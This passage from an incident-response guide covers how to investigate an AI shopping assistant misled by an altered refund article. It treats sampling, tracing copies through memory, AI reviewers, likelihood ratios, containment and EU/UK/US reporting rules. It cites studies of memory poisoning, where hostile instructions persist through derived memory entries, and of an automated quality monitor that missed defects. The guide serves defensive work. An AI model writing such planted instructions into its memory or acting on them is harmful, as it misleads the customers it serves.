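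The sample must be random because the first 200 conversations in the log would all come from the first few days, and conversations that led to complaints would overrepresent wrong answers.

The 23 per cent is lower than the rate in the replays, where the same article produced "90 days" in 14 of 20 answers. Those replays all used the question of a customer who had asked how long she had. Many of the other exposed customers wanted a returns label or an address, so the assistant had no reason to mention the refund window.

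A few of the 46 answers might have been wrong even with a correct article. If the assistant normally gets 2 per cent of refund questions wrong, that would account for at most about 4 of the 200. Staff should allow for this when they judge how much harm the article did, but those customers still belong on the list because they also have the wrong date.

The sample lets the retailer estimate how many conversations were affected, but it identifies only 46 of them. To find the rest, staff have to read the other 1,000 conversations, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes each.

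### Checking the interactions that look unexposed

The log might be incomplete, or the false text might have reached customers another way, so staff also review 400 of the 38,800 interactions for which the log shows no retrieval of the article. They find no errors in those 400.

| Group | Interactions | Reviewed | Wrong | Estimated total wrong | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the article | 1,200 | 200 | 46 | 276 | About 210 to 350 |
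| Did not retrieve it | 38,800 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 290 |

Finding no errors in 400 is consistent, by the rule of three, with an error rate of up to 0.75 per cent, or about 290 wrong answers in 38,800. The second group could therefore contain as many wrong answers as the first, so the retailer cannot yet claim that no one else was affected.

Staff can narrow the range by reviewing the conversations most likely to contain the error. Suppose 3,000 of the 38,800 were about returns. If staff reviewed 400 of those and found no errors, the upper limit on affected conversations among the 3,000 would be about 22. Staff would still need to check the other 35,800, which they can do with little effort using a text search.

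The search should look for "90 days", "three months" and the dates the assistant might have calculated. A customer who wrote on the day she bought something would have been given a date between 1 June (90 days after 3 March) and 15 June (90 days after 17 March). Staff can test the search on the 46 wrong answers they found by reading. If it finds 43 of them, it misses about 7 per cent, perhaps because the assistant wrote "you have until early summer".

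### Secondary copies

A search for the article's identifier finds only the interactions that used the article. During those interactions, the assistant may have saved a memory entry, written a summary, opened a support ticket or left an answer in the cache. Any of these can carry "90 days" into a later conversation in which the assistant never retrieved the article.

To trace such copies, staff list everything the assistant wrote during the 1,200 exposed interactions and pick out the items that repeat the false claim. They then search for later interactions that used those items, list what the assistant wrote in them, and repeat the process until they find nothing new. If another AI agent handles refunds and reads the tickets, staff need to search its memory in the same way. Human staff also read tickets, and one may have repeated the wrong date by phone, which no retrieval log would record.

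Suppose this tracing finds 25 later interactions with wrong answers, all among the 38,800 that looked unexposed. The random review of 400 had a 77 per cent chance of missing all 25. Tracing is therefore better than random sampling at finding rare copies.

Searching only for the original memory entry can also miss affected interactions. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when the hostile instruction came back in a task, it did so only through later copies in 1 to 8 per cent of cases, depending on the memory system. When they refined the instruction's wording for each system, the highest figure was 17.5 per cent.

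Responders can trace copies reliably only if the software records what each item came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording, for each memory retrieval, the query, the items returned, their original sources, and links to the answers, actions and memory entries that followed. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) builds such links into a graph of everything that depends on a faulty memory. The paper warns that a missing link can hide contaminated items and a false link can lead staff to discard good ones. The method doesn't attempt to reconstruct links from ordinary logs, so the agent's software must record them as it runs.

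Deciding which links to record is hard because a model may see a hundred messages when it writes a summary and use only two. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) compared a broad and a narrow rule while studying how to erase private information from an assistant's memory. The researchers planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in 128 recorded chat sessions and had a small language model write summaries and facts from them. For each session, the model also saw the three most similar memories it had written earlier.

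The broad rule treats a new memory as derived from everything the model saw when writing it. Under this rule, one message was linked to 58 later memories on average. The narrow rule links each memory only to the three items it most resembles, which reduced the average to 2.5. But after the researchers erased everything the narrow rule linked to the secrets, traces of 3 of the 35 secrets remained readable. With a larger model, traces of 13 of 71 remained. Erasing everything the broad rule linked to the secrets left no readable traces in either test.

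The broad rule therefore gives responders a list of exposed memories, most of which may be harmless. The small model copied the exact secret into at least one descendant in only 14 of the 35 cases. An operator can keep the list short by having the model write memories from short passages. When Ameur and colleagues gave the small model four messages at a time and no earlier memories, the average number of messages behind each new memory fell from 126 to about 4.

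*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on recorded tasks to measure how much outdated material an agent can still access after someone corrects a source. Between 76.5 and 90.1 per cent remained available, including summaries, stored answers and procedures built from that source. None of the six systems was designed to withdraw derived items. The researchers' own method withdraws all of them and restores an item only after rebuilding and checking it.

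When the records of what came from what were complete, this method left none of the outdated material in use. With 1 per cent of the links missing, it left 17.7 per cent in use, and with 5 per cent missing, 61.8 per cent, because one missing link may hide everything further down the chain. A retailer that cannot show its records are nearly complete should also run a text search of every data store.

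Most operators will have to find affected interactions by hand. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), which proposes its own graph for tracing derived messages, says current memory designs cannot remove a message together with everything the model derived from it. Ding and colleagues explain that deletion usually edits one representation of a record and leaves earlier summaries in place. According to Ameur and colleagues, the memory program mem0 copies the old text of a deleted entry into a history table, which is useful to an investigator who needs to see what it said.

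Official guidance only partly covers copies. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells responders to establish which users, sessions and documents an incident involved, what actions the assistant took and whether it sent data outside the organisation, but the list omits what the assistant wrote to its own memory. The Coalition for Secure AI lists "blast radius", meaning how far the damage reaches, among the factors responders should assess when they set priorities. For an assistant with memory, the blast radius has to include conversations after the original text was gone.

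### When nobody logged retrieval

Without a retrieval log, the retailer can't list the exposed interactions. It can still compare wrong answers with right ones and look for a feature, such as a topic, date, customer group or data source, that is much more common among the wrong ones. Epidemiologists use the same method to find which dish at a wedding made the guests ill.

Suppose staff search the assistant's answers and find 40 that promise a 90-day refund window. They also pick 80 correct answers about the refund window at random from the same two weeks. The chat log records which product each customer asked about, so they compare questions about clothing with questions about other products.

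| Customer asked about | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 34 | 28 |
| Other goods | 6 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 80 |

Clothing accounts for 85 per cent of the wrong answers and 35 per cent of the right ones. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in a million tries, according to Fisher's exact test. The staff would start with the articles about returning clothes and would soon find the one that changed on 3 March.

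The first row can't be used to estimate how often the assistant gets clothing questions wrong, because staff chose to include 40 wrong answers and 80 right ones. In that row, 34 of the 62 clothing answers are wrong, or 55 per cent, but the percentage would have been far lower if staff had included 800 right answers. The odds that an answer is about clothing are 34 to 6 among wrong answers and 28 to 52 among right ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 10.5. Including more right answers would not be expected to change this ratio.

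Staff can also use the comparison in place of the missing list, by reviewing all conversations about returning clothes since 3 March. They would probably miss about 15 per cent of the wrong answers, because 6 of the 40 known errors fall outside that group.

The result depends on how staff found the wrong answers. If they had relied on complaints, most of those they found might have been about clothing even if the assistant was giving everyone the same wrong date, because people return clothes more often than kettles and so discover a false promise sooner. Searching all the answers or reading a random sample avoids this reporting bias.

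Another change on the same day can also mislead staff. Suppose the provider updated the model on 3 March. Errors would begin that day whether the update or the article caused them, so comparing dates would not identify the cause. Staff could instead check a sister website that uses the same model with its own help articles. If its refund answers stayed correct after 3 March, the article is the more likely cause. Staff can then test this directly by running replays with the old model.

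Comparing many features makes a false alarm more likely, as does adding arms to a replay, so staff should check any promising feature against a new batch of conversations before relying on it.

### Using an AI reviewer

Reading 40,000 conversations at two minutes each would take more than 1,300 hours, so the retailer may want another AI model to review them. That model needs the correct refund window in its instructions, because if it looks up the policy in the contaminated knowledge base, it may mark every "90 days" as correct.

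Even then the AI reviewer will make mistakes, and staff can measure how often by testing it on the 200 conversations they have already read. Suppose it flags 37 of the 46 wrong answers (a sensitivity of about 80 per cent) and passes 146 of the 154 correct ones (a specificity of about 95 per cent). It then reads all 1,200 exposed conversations and flags 267, or 22.25 per cent.

Those flags include wrong answers that the reviewer caught and right answers that it flagged by mistake, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

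share flagged = sensitivity × true error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true error rate)

Solving for the true error rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the retailer, this is (0.2225 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 23 per cent (about 276 conversations). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval, which matters here because a sensitivity measured on only 46 wrong answers is uncertain.

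The correction fixes the total but not the list of names. The reviewer flagged 267 conversations, which is close to the true total of 276. But about 46 of the flagged conversations contain correct answers, and the reviewer missed about 55 customers who received the wrong date.

The correction is also of little use where errors are rare. On the 38,800 other interactions, a reviewer with 95 per cent specificity would flag about 1,940 correct answers. If its specificity were actually 94 per cent, the corrected count of errors would be about 500 too high. People would have to check the flagged conversations.

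A reviewer that flags nothing isn't reassuring either. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automated quality check on their company's food and drink ordering agent. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The researchers point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction has no data to adjust when there are no flags.

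The AI model behind the check had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about possible bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in confirming orders or tracking the customer's basket. But its form had boxes only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The final pass or fail depended on crashes and a few fixed tests, not on those scores. The study covers one product and mostly counts faults that recur, so its rates won't carry over to the retailer. Staff there can avoid the same failure by asking the reviewer one specific question, such as whether the answer gives a refund window other than 30 days, and reading every conversation it flags.

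AI reviewers can also flag too much. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to look for signs of vulnerable people in 2,977 UK police incident logs. Adjusting the model's counts to match human judgement lowered the estimate for every type of vulnerability. The retailer can't assume that its reviewer errs in one direction, so it has to measure both missed cases and false flags on its own conversations.

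### Privacy and missing records

Reviewing the 400 apparently unexposed conversations means reading messages from people who probably received correct answers. Some will have mentioned an illness, a debt or a home address. Staff can limit the intrusion by running the text search first, hiding names and addresses, and showing reviewers only the refund question and its answer. Only the person who contacts customers needs to know who they are.

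Stored memories need the same care. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide to AI agents that handle personal data. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, people's rights to see, correct or erase their data can extend to an agent's memories and logs, and excessive logging can be a form of intrusive monitoring. The law firm Pearl Cohen notes that the guide recommends separating memories into compartments and strictly limiting how long an organisation keeps them.

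If compartments let only one customer's sessions reach an entry, staff need to search only those sessions. Short retention makes the investigation harder. With only seven days of logs, staff would find about half of the exposed interactions. They could double that count to estimate the total for the full 14 days, but this assumes that customers asked about returns at the same rate in both weeks, and it would not identify the customers from the first week. The retailer could use its order records to list everyone who bought something that week and had not yet returned it, but most of them would never have spoken to the assistant. The logs would also omit any conversation erased at a customer's request.

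The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests that organisations store a redacted version or a hash of each prompt if they consider the full text too sensitive to keep. A hash is a short code calculated from the text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can read the text back from it. If the retailer kept a separate hash of each retrieved article, it could find every prompt that contained the altered version. A single hash of the whole prompt would not work, because each customer's message is different and would change the code. Neither kind of hash records the assistant's answer, so staff could count the exposed interactions but not the affected ones.

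The operator of a personal assistant may have no good reason to read users' memories, but it can ask users to check their own. Microsoft advises people who have clicked a suspicious link to open their assistant's list of saved memories and delete any entry they don't remember creating. Asking users to check protects their privacy, but the operator learns about a false memory only if the user recognises and reports it.

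## Reaching a judgement and knowing how sure it is

The retailer's staff have replays, a traced article and a list of misled customers. Many teams have to decide with much less evidence, perhaps one complaint and a couple of quick tests. These teams need to know how much each finding should change their minds, and when they can act without being sure.

### What each finding is worth

A finding is good evidence of contamination if it is common when stored text is causing the errors and rare when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding in the first case divided by its probability in the second. A finding that is equally common in both cases has a ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way, even if it looks alarming.

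| Finding | Worth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated users get the same wrong answer | Strong evidence of a shared cause | A service-wide fault, or a lasting weakness in the model, can produce the same pattern |
| The error stops in repeated replays when staff remove one text | Strong evidence that the text causes the error | The text may still be true, and the model may have misapplied it |
| A search of other interactions finds no similar errors | Strong evidence of an isolated error | The search must be large enough and cover the right interactions |
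| Memory contains an entry that nobody can explain | Weak | Assistants save many harmless entries on their own; one that repeats the false claim and predates the error is much better evidence |
| The errors began soon after a document changed | Weak | The provider may have updated the model on the same day |
| One customer complains | Weak | A one-in-1,000 mistake and an article that misled 276 people can both lead to one complaint |
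| One replay gives the right answer | Only seems to settle the matter | The altered article was in the context for 6 correct answers out of 20 |
| Nobody else has complained | Only seems to settle the matter | Customers may not discover a wrong refund date for weeks |
| The model explains its own mistake | Only seems to settle the matter | Models often blame their reasoning when a distorted record is at fault |

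A correct answer on replay is stronger evidence against contamination when the suspect text misleads the model more often. The assistant answers correctly about 30 per cent of the time with the altered article in the context and 98 per cent of the time without it, so a single correct answer is about three times as likely if there is no contamination. For a memory entry that misleads the model only a quarter of the time, the rates are 75 and 98 per cent, so a correct answer is only 1.3 times as likely without contamination.

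Unexplained writes to memory deserve similar caution, because ordinary activity can often look like an attack. Leong's filter flagged about a quarter or more of harmless sessions.

### Combining two findings

As an example with invented figures, suppose that one in ten of the retailer's past wrong answers came from contaminated context, so the odds of contamination for a new complaint are 1 to 9. A second, unconnected customer then reports the same wrong answer, which staff judge to be eight times more likely if the context is contaminated. They remove a suspect article in a few replays and the error stops, which they judge to be 20 times more likely if the context is contaminated.

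To update the odds, staff multiply them by each likelihood ratio in turn:

1/9 × 8 × 20 = 160/9, or about 18 to 1

Odds of 18 to 1 equal a probability of about 95 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 complaints. It assumes that a second report follows in 80 per cent of contaminated cases and 10 per cent of the others, and that the removal test stops the error in 80 per cent of contaminated cases and 4 per cent of the others.

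| Complaints remaining | Contaminated | Not contaminated | Share contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A second report follows | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| The removal test also stops the error | 64 | 3.6 | 95% |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two findings are independent within each column, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely. A correct article about Christmas gifts could cause both findings even when the context isn't contaminated. If the model wrongly applies the article's 90-day window to coats, several customers will complain, and the error will stop when staff remove the article. Suppose such articles raise the number in the last row from 3.6 to 18. The share contaminated then falls to 64 in 82, or 78 per cent. Once staff know about the second report, the removal test result is only four times as likely under contamination, so the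 odds are 1/9 × 8 × 4, or about 3.6 to 1.

The second report may also add no new evidence. If the first customer's husband wrote it about the same conversation, only the removal test counts, and the odds are 20 to 9, or 69 per cent.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one complaint in 100 came from contaminated context, the same two independent findings would give a 62 per cent probability of contamination. A company without a record of past cases should calculate the result for several starting odds and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

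A ratio of 20 for the retailer's full set of replays allows for explanations other than chance. Chance would almost never produce such a clear result, but staff might have loaded the wrong customer's log, or the article might be true but misapplied. If problems like these produce the same result in 4 per cent of uncontaminated cases, the ratio can't exceed 25, however many replays the staff run.

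### Four possible verdicts

An investigation can end in one of four verdicts. Each verdict needs a minimum of evidence, and staff should write down in advance what would make them reopen it.

| Verdict | Least evidence needed | What should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | A complete record of the context; a cause confined to that session, or replays that go wrong no more often than the background rate; no false text left in storage; a search that finds no cluster of the same error | An unrelated user reports the same error; staff discover a gap in the logs |
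| Contaminated | An identified text that is false or hostile; a record that it was in the context; repeated replays in which the error falls when staff remove it | The error continues after cleaning; the text proves to be true |
| Service-wide fault | Errors on fresh accounts with clean context; a marked fall with an earlier model, configuration or healthy server, or the provider's confirmation of a fault that fits the times | The errors turn out to follow one document or one group's memory; they continue after the repair |
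| Undetermined | A list of the tests staff ran, the records they lack and the explanations still open | A missing record arrives; another report comes in; the review date passes |

If the verdict is contamination, staff can record separately whether someone planted the text, and "unknown" is an acceptable entry.

Contamination and a service-wide fault can also occur together. If a model update makes the assistant rely more on help articles, an old false article may start to mislead customers on the day of the update. The error would then appear less often both in replays with the old model and in replays with the article removed, and staff should record both causes.

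A verdict of contamination rests on three claims: the text was in the context, it caused the error, and it is false. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) are only as confident in a result as in its most uncertain component. Their method estimates trends in AI harm from public data, but the rule also suits a single investigation. It can still overstate confidence. If staff are 90 per cent sure of each of the three claims, and the doubts are unrelated, they should be only 73 per cent sure of all three.

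When staff can't explain a case, they should call it undetermined rather than isolated. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a similar practice, "principled abstention". When the experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree on a range, the analyst gives no estimate and reports the lack of one as a finding. Microsoft similarly warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, and that responders shouldn't wait for certainty before acting. If the retailer's vendor had deleted the retrieval logs, the right verdict would be "undetermined". The retailer should then keep whatever restrictions it can sustain and set a date to review the case.

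### Why "isolated" needs a search

An empty complaints queue isn't enough to judge an error isolated. Suppose 276 customers have received the wrong date, and each had a one in 200 chance of noticing and complaining by 17 March. There is about a 60 per cent chance that the retailer has received no more than one complaint, so a quiet queue would be likely even with a large problem.

Responders cannot rely on automatic alarms alone. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that an attack on a chatbot may look like an ordinary successful request to security teams' monitoring systems. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent for other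 cloud services. Invalid outputs were often reported by users. The gap may have narrowed since, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. OWASP places organisations that learn of incidents from user complaints on the lowest of its four levels of detection.

Staff can call the error isolated only after looking for other cases and finding none. They could read 300 randomly chosen answers to refund questions from the same two weeks. If none promised 90 days, the rate of that error would probably be below 1 per cent. The verdict should include this limit, because 1 per cent of several thousand refund questions is still dozens of customers.

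Finding a few other mistakes wouldn't rule out an isolated error. With a background error rate of 2 per cent, about 6 of the 300 answers would be wrong. Staff should check whether the wrong answers agree with each other. If all six give 90 days, that suggests a shared cause, but if they give different numbers, such as 14, 45 and 60, they look like unconnected slips.

Staff would never find a false entry in one customer's private memory by sampling other customers' conversations. If they suspect such an entry, they need to read that customer's later sessions and test a copy of the memory.

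### Acting before the verdict

If responders wrongly judge an error to be isolated, the false text stays in use. At the retailer, the altered article misled roughly 20 customers a day. If each false promise costs £40 to put right, every day of delay costs about £800.

A wrong verdict of "contaminated" wastes money on a restriction that nobody needed. Suppose that withdrawing the suspect article costs £80 a day in staff time and vaguer answers. The retailer should withdraw it when

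probability of contamination × daily harm prevented > daily cost of the restriction

With these invented figures, the threshold is 80/800, or 10 per cent. The first complaint alone raises the probability of contamination to about that level, and an independent second report raises it to 47 per cent. Staff can therefore contain the problem as if the context were contaminated long before they have enough evidence to conclude that it is.

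The same calculation can rule out a drastic measure. Having human staff answer all 300 or so daily questions about returns, at £4 each, would cost £1,200 a day, more than the harm it would prevent even if contamination were certain. An assistant that advises on medicines would have a far lower threshold for acting, because one wrong answer could injure someone.

Published advice mostly favours early action. Microsoft considers the harm from unnecessary escalation minor and the harm from delay potentially severe. The Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for MINJA has responders suspend access to memory on suspicion alone. OWASP's example target for a critical incident allows less than 15 minutes to begin containment, which is too short to run and mark a full set of replays, and up to four hours to remove the cause.

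Teams have good reason not to act on suspicion. If one complaint in ten comes from contaminated context, a team that restricts something after every complaint will be wrong nine times out of ten. False alarms already take up responders' time. In the Microsoft incident data, the false-alarm rate was 11.0 per cent for generative AI services and 3.8 per cent for other services. A team that has answered many false alarms may also be slow to respond to a real one.

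Needless memory wipes do more harm, because they discard good entries too. A wipe can also hide the real cause. If a faulty server caused the errors and engineers happened to repair it the same afternoon as the wipe, the errors would stop and staff would blame the memory. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that engineers facing tight deadlines favour quick measures such as rollback, which can restore a service without showing what was wrong with it.

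The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes disagreement over whether to take precautions or wait for harm. Much of the objection to precautions applies to measures that staff can't reverse. Withdrawing an article or blocking one memory entry is easy to undo, so a modest suspicion can justify it. Deletion and full rollback need the evidence listed for a verdict of contamination. To limit the harm from false alarms, staff can give each restriction an expiry time and renew it only if the evidence still supports it.

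### Recording severity and doubt

Staff also have to rate how serious the incident is, which usually determines how many people work on it and how fast. Severity is separate from certainty. Staff may be certain that an assistant gave a false refund date, which is a minor error, and think it unlikely that a hospital's AI assistant has been poisoned, which would be grave.

Published schemes treat scope differently. OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 on five kinds of impact and takes the highest score as the overall severity. Its measure of spread includes the number of customers or decisions the wrong output influenced. tianpan.co's *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy* (2026), an engineering blog post, begins with whether a failure affects a single session or a whole group of users, which is close to the distinction between an isolated error and contaminated context. In *When should an AI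 incident trigger an international response*, a proposed framework for governments, assessors decide whether an incident stands alone or belongs to a pattern before they score the harm. A few dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights, trigger a response before anyone has confirmed harm.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) ranks actual harm separately from potential harm, which it calls a hazard. Under this approach, the altered article was a hazard until it first misled a customer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures and attacks involving AI agents, likewise marks an impact as real only when someone has suffered a real consequence.

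Several databases have a separate field for uncertainty. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes software that scores the severity of each kind of harm and adds a confidence rating based on whether the reports contain enough information. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the tracker's data as having separate columns for confidence, missing information and the number of people, and as distinguishing direct harm from indirect and inferred harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* leaves unknown values visibly blank and flags cases in which the AI's causal role is debatable.

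Singh's *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification* combines severity and doubt in one score. Weak evidence about the cause can lower the score but never raise it, and low confidence sends the case to a human reviewer. This guards against exaggerated reports, but evidence is weakest in the first hours, when containment would prevent the most harm. A responder who saw only the reduced score might wait too long to contain the incident. Singh is the sole author and published the proposal to stop others patenting the idea.

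Separate fields suit the retailer better. On the first afternoon it could record "severity: low to moderate; people exposed: up to 1,200; cause: probably a help article; confidence: 47 per cent". It could then revise the confidence as it learned more, without obscuring the possible harm.

None of these scales is precise. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) acknowledges that the severity ratings in its study of self-driving car incidents reflect analysts' judgement, and calls for validated scales like those road-safety agencies use for injuries.

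Official guidance is still developing. In slides titled *AI Incident Management*, the American standards agency NIST plans one workstream on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. A responder examining an altered article often can't tell at first which applies.

### Testing the verdict after cleaning

If the altered article caused the errors, correcting it and removing every copy should stop them. Staff should write down this prediction, with an expected error rate, before they check. For the retailer, the prediction might be "about 2 per cent of refund answers wrong, and almost none giving 90 days".

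Staff then put 300 differently worded refund questions to the cleaned assistant, each in a new session with the cache turned off. At an error rate of 2 per cent, they should expect about 6 wrong answers, and there is only about a 4 per cent chance of getting 11 or more. The retailer could therefore decide in advance to reopen the case if there are at least 11. If some contaminated text remained and the true rate were 5 per cent, this rule would detect the problem nearly nine times in ten. Staff should also check the context of any answer that promises 90 days, even if the total is low, because it may reveal a copy of the text that they missed.

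These questions are useful only if they can trigger the fault. Staff can check by asking them on an isolated copy of the assistant that still has the altered article. If the copy answers them all correctly, the questions don't trigger the fault, and correct answers from the cleaned assistant are little evidence that the clean-up worked. Testing both on the same day also helps staff account for model updates. If the provider has just updated the model and both now answer correctly, the update may have fixed the fault.

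Tests can't cover everything customers will ask, so staff also need a monitoring period. Counting relevant interactions is more useful than counting days. The retailer's article enters about 600 interactions a week. If staff check all of them for a week and find no promise of 90 days, they can put the rate of that error below about 0.5 per cent. They should check live answers with the cache back on, because customers may still be receiving stored ones.

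Waiting to see whether an error recurs works badly when the suspected source is the AI's stored memory of one customer. She may ask about refunds twice a year, so months without another error would be almost no evidence that the memory is sound. Staff can instead test a copy of the memory with many questions, and check the live version the next time she asks about refunds.

If the assistant passes, its new error rate becomes the baseline for later monitoring, as OWASP recommends. If it fails, staff should check the contexts of the wrong answers for "90 days", which would suggest an incomplete clean-up. If the contexts are clean and the errors still exceed the expected rate, contamination was at most part of the explanation, and the retailer should reconsider its verdict and test for a service-wide fault.

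## How the judgement changes legal duties to report

A company whose AI assistant gives wrong answers may have to report them to a regulator, its investors or the people affected. Most reporting laws depend on how much harm an event did, whether someone breached the company's security, and whether several small events had the same cause, and few require a report just because an answer was wrong. Responders examine the same questions when they investigate contaminated context, so their verdict can create a duty to report or remove one.

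If one altered article misled about 276 of the retailer's customers, a regulator may treat this as a single event with about 276 victims. If each customer had instead encountered an unrelated error, probably none of those small events would need a report. An isolated error can also create a duty to report. If a customer tricks the assistant into revealing another customer's address, the retailer has disclosed personal data, even though nothing harmful stays in storage.

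Most of the detailed rules come from the European Union, so suppose the retailer sells there as well as in Britain.

### Rules that combine small incidents

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which remains in force, sets out when certain digital businesses must treat an incident as significant and report it under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. These businesses include cloud providers, managed service providers and online marketplaces. A shop that sells only its own goods isn't an online marketplace, but one that lets other traders sell to consumers on its website usually is. A vendor that runs assistants for shops may count as a cloud or managed service provider.

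An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. Smaller incidents count together as one significant incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed that threshold. The total includes customer compensation, staff overtime, legal fees and forensic work, but not fines or later system improvements.

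Suppose a large vendor loses €300,000 in March because a false text misleads its clients' customers, and another €250,000 in May when similar errors return. If a leftover copy of the March text caused the May errors, the total is €550,000 and the vendor must report. If a model update caused them, the incidents have different causes and neither reaches the threshold alone. Because the rule uses the word "apparent", the vendor can't avoid the duty by pointing out that it hasn't proved the connection.

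The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets similar rules for banks, insurers and other financial companies. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), also in force, they must report an incident as major if it affected critical services and met one of two further conditions. Either someone gained malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses, or the incident crossed at least two of these thresholds:

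- it affected more than 10 per cent of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 of them, or a similarly large share of transactions or trading partners;
- it lasted more than 24 hours, or interrupted a critical service for more than two hours;
- it reached the media, brought repeated complaints from different clients, or harmed the company's reputation in certain other ways;
- it had an impact in at least two EU countries;
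- it damaged or exposed data in a way that hurt the business or its ability to meet regulatory requirements;
- it cost more than €100,000.

The judgement can change how long an incident is considered to have lasted. Suppose that from 3 to 17 March, an altered article causes a bank's assistant to misstate the charge for repaying a loan early. Treated as one incident with one cause, this lasted two weeks and crossed the 24-hour threshold. Repeated complaints from different clients would cross another threshold. If the model had instead made unrelated mistakes, each would have lasted only as long as one conversation. The bank would still need to decide whether the assistant affected a critical service and whether the event compromised the security of its systems, which is part of DORA's definition of an incident. If an editor altered the article by mistake, the event may not have compromised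 security.

DORA also treats incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. Financial companies, apart from the smallest and some others, must check for such patterns every month. A bank that files complaints only by customer would struggle to do this.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence, or "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", that jeopardises a listed company's information systems or the information in them. When the SEC adopted this definition in 2023, its examples of such a series were one attacker making many small attacks and several attackers exploiting the same weakness. The company must disclose the series if it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.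 The SEC sets no fixed threshold or six-month period.

In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), banking and securities associations asked the SEC to change its cybersecurity disclosure rules. According to freewritings.law, they mainly wanted the SEC to rescind the incident-reporting requirement or narrow it significantly. In November, A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) described SEC proposals that include changes to executive pay disclosure, quarterly reports and share offerings. The incident rule apparently remained in force, but a listed company should check its current text.

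### When an attack lowers the threshold

Under the European Commission's NIS2 rules, any compromise of an online marketplace's data is significant if the company suspects malicious action, however few people it affected. Without that suspicion, the compromise is significant only if it affected more than 5 per cent of the marketplace's users in the EU or more than 1 million of them, whichever is fewer, or if it met a general test such as the €500,000 loss. The same two rules apply to cloud and managed service providers.

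Suppose the retailer lets other traders sell on its site and has 50,000 users in the EU. It would have to report an innocent error in its data only if the error affected more than 2,500 of them, so an altered article that reached at most 1,200 people would not qualify. But if the retailer suspected that an intruder had changed the article, it would have to report even if only one customer had read it.

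The NIS2 rules for providers of the internet's address system suggest that an authorised edit can compromise data. They exempt errors caused by misconfiguration only if these affect fewer than 1,000 domain names and no more than 1 per cent of those the provider manages. This exemption would be unnecessary if honest mistakes never counted. The European Commission's DORA rules define damage to the integrity of data more narrowly, as a "non-authorised modification" that makes data inaccurate or incomplete. If a bank employee had permission to edit the article and typed the wrong number, the error would probably fall outside that definition.

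The SEC has explained that even an accident can be an "unauthorised" occurrence, giving the example of a company that exposes customer data by mistake. An editor who uses her own account to change an article she is responsible for seems a weaker case, because nobody gained access or acted without permission.

### When altered memory is a personal data breach

Article 4(12) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, that data. Britain's version has the same definition. A wrong answer from an AI is therefore a breach only if both personal data and a security failure were involved.

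| What happened | Personal data breach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes the refund article | Not by itself | The article contains nothing about an identifiable person |
| An intruder changes the assistant's notes about customers | Yes | Someone altered personal data without permission |
| A fault shows one customer's notes to another | Yes | Unauthorised disclosure counts even without an attacker |
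| Staff accidentally wipe customers' notes and have no backup | Usually | Accidental loss of personal data counts |
| The model invents a customer's order history | Usually not | The information is inaccurate, but security did not fail |
| A hostile document makes the assistant save a false note about a user | Arguably | The attacker altered personal data, but through the assistant's own permitted access |

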